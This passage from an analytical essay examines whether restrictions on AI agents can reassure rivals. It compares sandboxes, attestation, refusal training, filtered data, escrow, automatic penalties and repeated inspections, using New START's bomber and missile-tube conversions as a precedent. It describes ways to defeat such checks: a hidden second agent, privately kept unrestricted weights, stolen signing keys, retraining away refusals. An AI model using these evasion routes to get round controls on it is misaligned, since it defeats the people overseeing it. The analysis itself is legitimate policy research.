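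Finally, A may genuinely comply with the limits at first and drop them once it is strong enough. Patell and Guest expect an aggressive state to wait in this way if the eventual gains are large. Verifying A's present limits can't detect this, because A really is running what it declared. B needs to know what A will want in three years, which even A's managers may not know. By waiting, A gives up only the attacks it could have made in the meantime, which may be none if it was too weak to attack anyway.

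### Comparing the restrictions

In the table below, "measured" entries come from tests, many of them on small or experimental systems. "Argued" entries rest on researchers' reasoning or on inferences from how a restriction works. "Unknown" means nobody appears to have a figure.

| Restriction | Cost to a security-seeking agent | Cost to a greedy agent of faking it | Reversal time | What an outsider would notice |
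|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions and sandboxes | Measured: almost no lost tasks with Progent, 21 percentage points for GPT-5.5 with multi-CaMeL | Argued: the rent for a second agent | Argued: minutes | Argued: nothing, unless A has to show every change of policy |
| Attested software | Measured: answers 25–38% slower | Measured: under $1,000 of equipment, for someone who can open the machine | Argued: minutes, to load another program | Measured: a failed check after simulated tampering. Argued: nothing if A has stolen the signing key |
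| Design that works only on home ground | Argued: A can't shut down an attacker's server | Unknown | Unknown | Argued: break-ins during a test on an unfamiliar network |
| Refusal training and filters | Argued: the model declines some harmless requests | Argued: almost nothing for whoever holds the weights | Measured: usually a few hundred steps of retraining. Argued: minutes to switch off a filter | Argued: nothing, if the developer uses the unrestricted model in private |
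| Filtered training data | Measured: under 1% of training computation, for biology. Unknown: the loss of useful skills if the filter targets hacking | Argued: the price of a second, unfiltered model | Measured: more than 17 hours on two graphics processors, for biology. Unknown for hacking | Argued: nothing, without access to the data or permission to retrain the model |
| Hardware limits | Unknown | Argued: the price of a few unregistered chips | Argued: until a time lock expires | Argued: a broken seal or missed update, but not the extra chips |
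| Published patches | Argued: staff time | Argued: almost nothing, if A withholds one flaw | Argued: A can't undo them on machines that have the patch | Argued: the withheld flaw, if somebody else finds it |

B needs the column on faking most, but that column has only one measured entry. We have that figure because security researchers look for ways to break attestation and publish what they find. No comparable estimate exists for the cost of running a hidden agent for a year without getting caught.

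A second agent also costs about the same however strict the limits on the first one are. If A tightens its guard agent's permissions until the agent completes half as many repairs, A loses that work whether it is security-seeking or greedy, but a greedy A that runs a second agent can attack just as well as before. Beyond some point, stricter limits on the declared agent reduce the work an honest A gets done without making deception much harder.

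### Bombers and missile tubes under New START

The United States and Russia argued at length about reversal time. Their New START treaty, in force from February 2011 to February 2026, let each side deploy up to 1,550 nuclear warheads on up to 700 launchers (missile silos, submarine tubes and bombers). It also capped each side's launchers at 800, including those not in use. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, the limit of 800 was meant to stop either side from keeping a large reserve for a quick "break out" of the treaty.

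The United States met the limits partly by converting launchers. It disabled four tubes on each of its 14 missile submarines by removing the gas generators that eject the missiles and bolting the covers shut. It also modified 30 of its B-52 bombers to carry only conventional weapons. In 2018 Russia complained that it could not confirm that 56 tubes and 41 bombers had lost their nuclear role. The Nautilus Institute's *After New START* mentions ten more B-52s that the Air Force could bring back from storage, which may account for ten of the 11 extra bombers in Russia's count.

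*Despite Obfuscations, New START Data Shows Continued Value Of Treaty* (Federation of American Scientists, 2019) reports that Russia wrote to the US Congress about this. The United States replied that it had followed rules Russia had agreed to, and the treaty did not require conversions to be irreversible. Russian inspectors could also keep checking the tubes while the treaty lasted. But the treaty did require that the other side be able to confirm conversions, so Russia's complaint had some basis.

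Reversal turned out to be cheap. In *Air Force says restoring nukes on some B-52s would cost $4.5 million*, Albon (2024) reported that the $4.5 million would cover about 30 bombers, or $150,000 each. An Air Force official called the work "relatively easy", but it would take until 2029. The Air Force expected to do it during maintenance visits, which it schedules two years ahead. For the submarines, Congress provided $62 million in July 2025, about $1.1 million per tube if it covers all 56. In *The Aftermath* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists expected that job to take several months, if not years.

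The Nautilus Institute points out that the law permits but does not require the Air Force to restore the bombers. After the treaty expired, the Air Force said it was ready to do so if ordered, according to The War Zone's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads*. Semafor's *US weighs expanding its nuclear weapons arsenal* (2026) reported within a week of the expiry that the Navy had begun putting more missiles on some submarines. That report is hard to reconcile with an estimate that reopening the tubes would take months or years, or with Congress having set the money aside for work after 1 March.

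Russia was right that the United States could undo the conversions, but undoing them would not prove that the United States was greedy. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023, and after that a security-seeking state might well want its old options back. The pressure to restore the bombers came largely from Congress. Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, said in 2024 that the Defense Department wasn't interested in restoring them.

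The two sides also argued about some of the slower ways to break out. The United States still had nuclear-capable bombers, and the Federation of American Scientists estimates that it could arm them within days or weeks from stores at their bases. Russia also had a reserve, with which it could in theory increase its deployed arsenal by up to 60%, arming bombers in hours or days, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). A counterpart should therefore judge a restriction by the fastest way around it. If A's restricted model would take months to retrain, but A has saved the original, the reversal time is the few minutes it takes to load the file.

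Russia at least had plenty of warning, because Congress debated the bombers in public in 2024, well before the treaty expired. A's managers can change their agent's permissions without a public debate, so B may get no warning.

### Collateral and chips held abroad

B could try to raise the penalty, *L*, through escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable and returns it only if the owner keeps its promise. Patell and Guest consider escrow as a way for the United States to reassure its rivals, and see three difficulties.

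They first ask when the owner should get its property back. If the date is fixed, a greedy owner can wait for it and attack the next day. Depositing computer chips might avoid this problem, because the United States could leave them in a foreign country indefinitely and use them over the internet. The host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. Alternatively, the third party could keep the deposit for a set period after the United States reached an agreed level of AI. Rivals could use that time to negotiate or catch up.

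Another difficulty is that the deposit must grow with A's possible gain. In the illustrative accounting, a penalty of 100 deters A if B has a 55% chance of detecting the fake. If A's possible gain grew from 60 to 600, the penalty would have to rise to about 1,080. Patell and Guest suggest deposits that grow with the economy, or historical artefacts, which AI can't make more plentiful. But a deposit large enough to deter a greedy state may be politically impossible. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment could outweigh the stakes when states think their survival depends on the outcome.

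A state powerful enough to dominate its rivals might also take the deposit back by force. But the host could destroy the chips as soon as it noticed an attack on a rival, so the attacker would have to strike the host and the rival at once, which is harder than striking one.

A smaller version might work for A and B, although applying the idea to companies is an inference. A would run its guard agent on machines in a neutral company's data centre, and the company would cut A off if A attacked B. As with attestation, a security-seeking A would have to trust the data centre's staff. Access to the machines would serve as collateral, but A would lose it only if somebody could show that A was behind the attack. The collateral would raise the penalty for attacking B but wouldn't help B detect a second agent or a hired criminal.

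### Automatic penalties

A host might hesitate to destroy valuable chips, or take a bribe to leave them alone. Automatic degradation would avoid both problems by locking or destroying an attacker's assets without waiting for anyone to decide. Patell and Guest find a partial precedent in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Any participant could report a serious breach to the United Nations Security Council, and sanctions would then return automatically unless the Council voted within a set period to keep them lifted.

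Patell and Guest are unsure whether a device of this kind should have a similar way to stop the penalty. A dominant state might use it to block its own punishment, but a false alarm could be disastrous without it. The device could lock the assets for a while instead of destroying them, but that penalty might be too small to deter anyone.

False alarms can even drive away the security-seeking type while the greedy type still accepts. In the earlier example, B's trust was worth 20 to a security-seeking A, and A lost 5 from the restriction. If the device has a 5% chance of misfiring, a penalty of 100 adds an expected loss of 5, and A still accepts. A penalty of 400 adds an expected loss of 20, so A refuses. A greedy A that gains 60 and loses 5 from faking might still accept the larger penalty. If its total chance of setting off the device were 10%, it would expect to lose 45 and come out 15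 ahead. A larger penalty is useful only if the device is much more likely to go off for real attackers than for innocent owners.

The owner can also train a new AI system that the device doesn't cover. Patell and Guest note that the cost of building a replacement would discourage this a little. They also suggest, much more speculatively, that the device could fire if it detected an attempt to build one, but somebody would still have to find the hidden project.

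### Making restrictions slow or impossible to undo

Physical changes come closest to permanently stopping A from restoring a capability. A chip can blow its own fuses, and a submarine crew can't easily remove concrete from a missile tube. Deleting a model's weights is much weaker evidence, because A can't prove that it has no other copy.

Irreversible limits can hurt an honest agent that later comes under attack. Suppose A permanently gives up the ability to shut down outside machines, and that ability would save it 100 in a serious attack by a third company. If the chance of such an attack is 10%, the expected loss is 10. Adding the original loss of 5 gives 15, which is still less than the 20 that B's trust is worth. If the chance is 20%, the total is 25, and even a security-seeking A refuses the limit. States face the same choice. Filling the American tubes with concrete would have reassured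 Russia more, but it would have left the United States with fewer options when Russia suspended the treaty.

A limit that can only be lifted slowly is a compromise. If A needs a month to lift it and B can see the process start, B has time to prepare, and A can still respond to a threat that builds gradually. However, a sudden attack would be over before A could lift the limit. A and B might shorten the delay for emergencies, but a greedy A could stage an emergency, as it could with an active shield.

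Limits that outlast a single AI system are even harder to build. Patell and Guest describe a system that would help to build its successor only if the successor had the same limits and would pass them on. This could stop an owner from using today's restricted system to build an unrestricted one. But developers don't know how to make current systems reliably refuse requests, let alone make that refusal last across generations of systems. Patell and Guest also warn that such inherited limits could stop developers from correcting a system's goals after a mistake, and that someone could use them to preserve badly chosen or malicious principles.

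### Checking repeatedly

Repeated inspections raise the chance of detection, *D*. If one inspection has a 10% chance of exposing a fake, eight independent inspections have a combined chance of 57%, just above the 55% needed in the example. But inspections often won't be independent. If every inspection looks only at A's declared machines, the eighth is no more likely than the first to find an agent running elsewhere.

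New START depended on frequent checks. By March 2019, the United States and Russia had conducted 294 on-site inspections and exchanged 17,516 notifications about their forces, according to the Federation of American Scientists. After Russia stopped cooperating in 2023, the Deep Cuts Commission (2023), a group of arms control experts, expected that each side could still count the other's missiles and bombers with fairly high confidence but would grow less sure of the number of deployed warheads. In its report for 2024, the US government judged that Russia "may have exceeded" the warhead limit by a small number for part of the year. An inspection of A's agent would become outdated much faster, since A can replace software in minutes.

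None of this exposes an A that obeys its limits only until it is strong enough to drop them. But B can watch how A's position changes. If A buys many more chips, gains access to a much stronger model, or stops depending on B's cooperation, the old penalty may no longer outweigh what A could gain by attacking. B could arrange in advance for such changes to trigger a new negotiation, with a larger deposit or a longer time lock. A would have to agree to this early, while it still needed B's trust enough to accept these terms.
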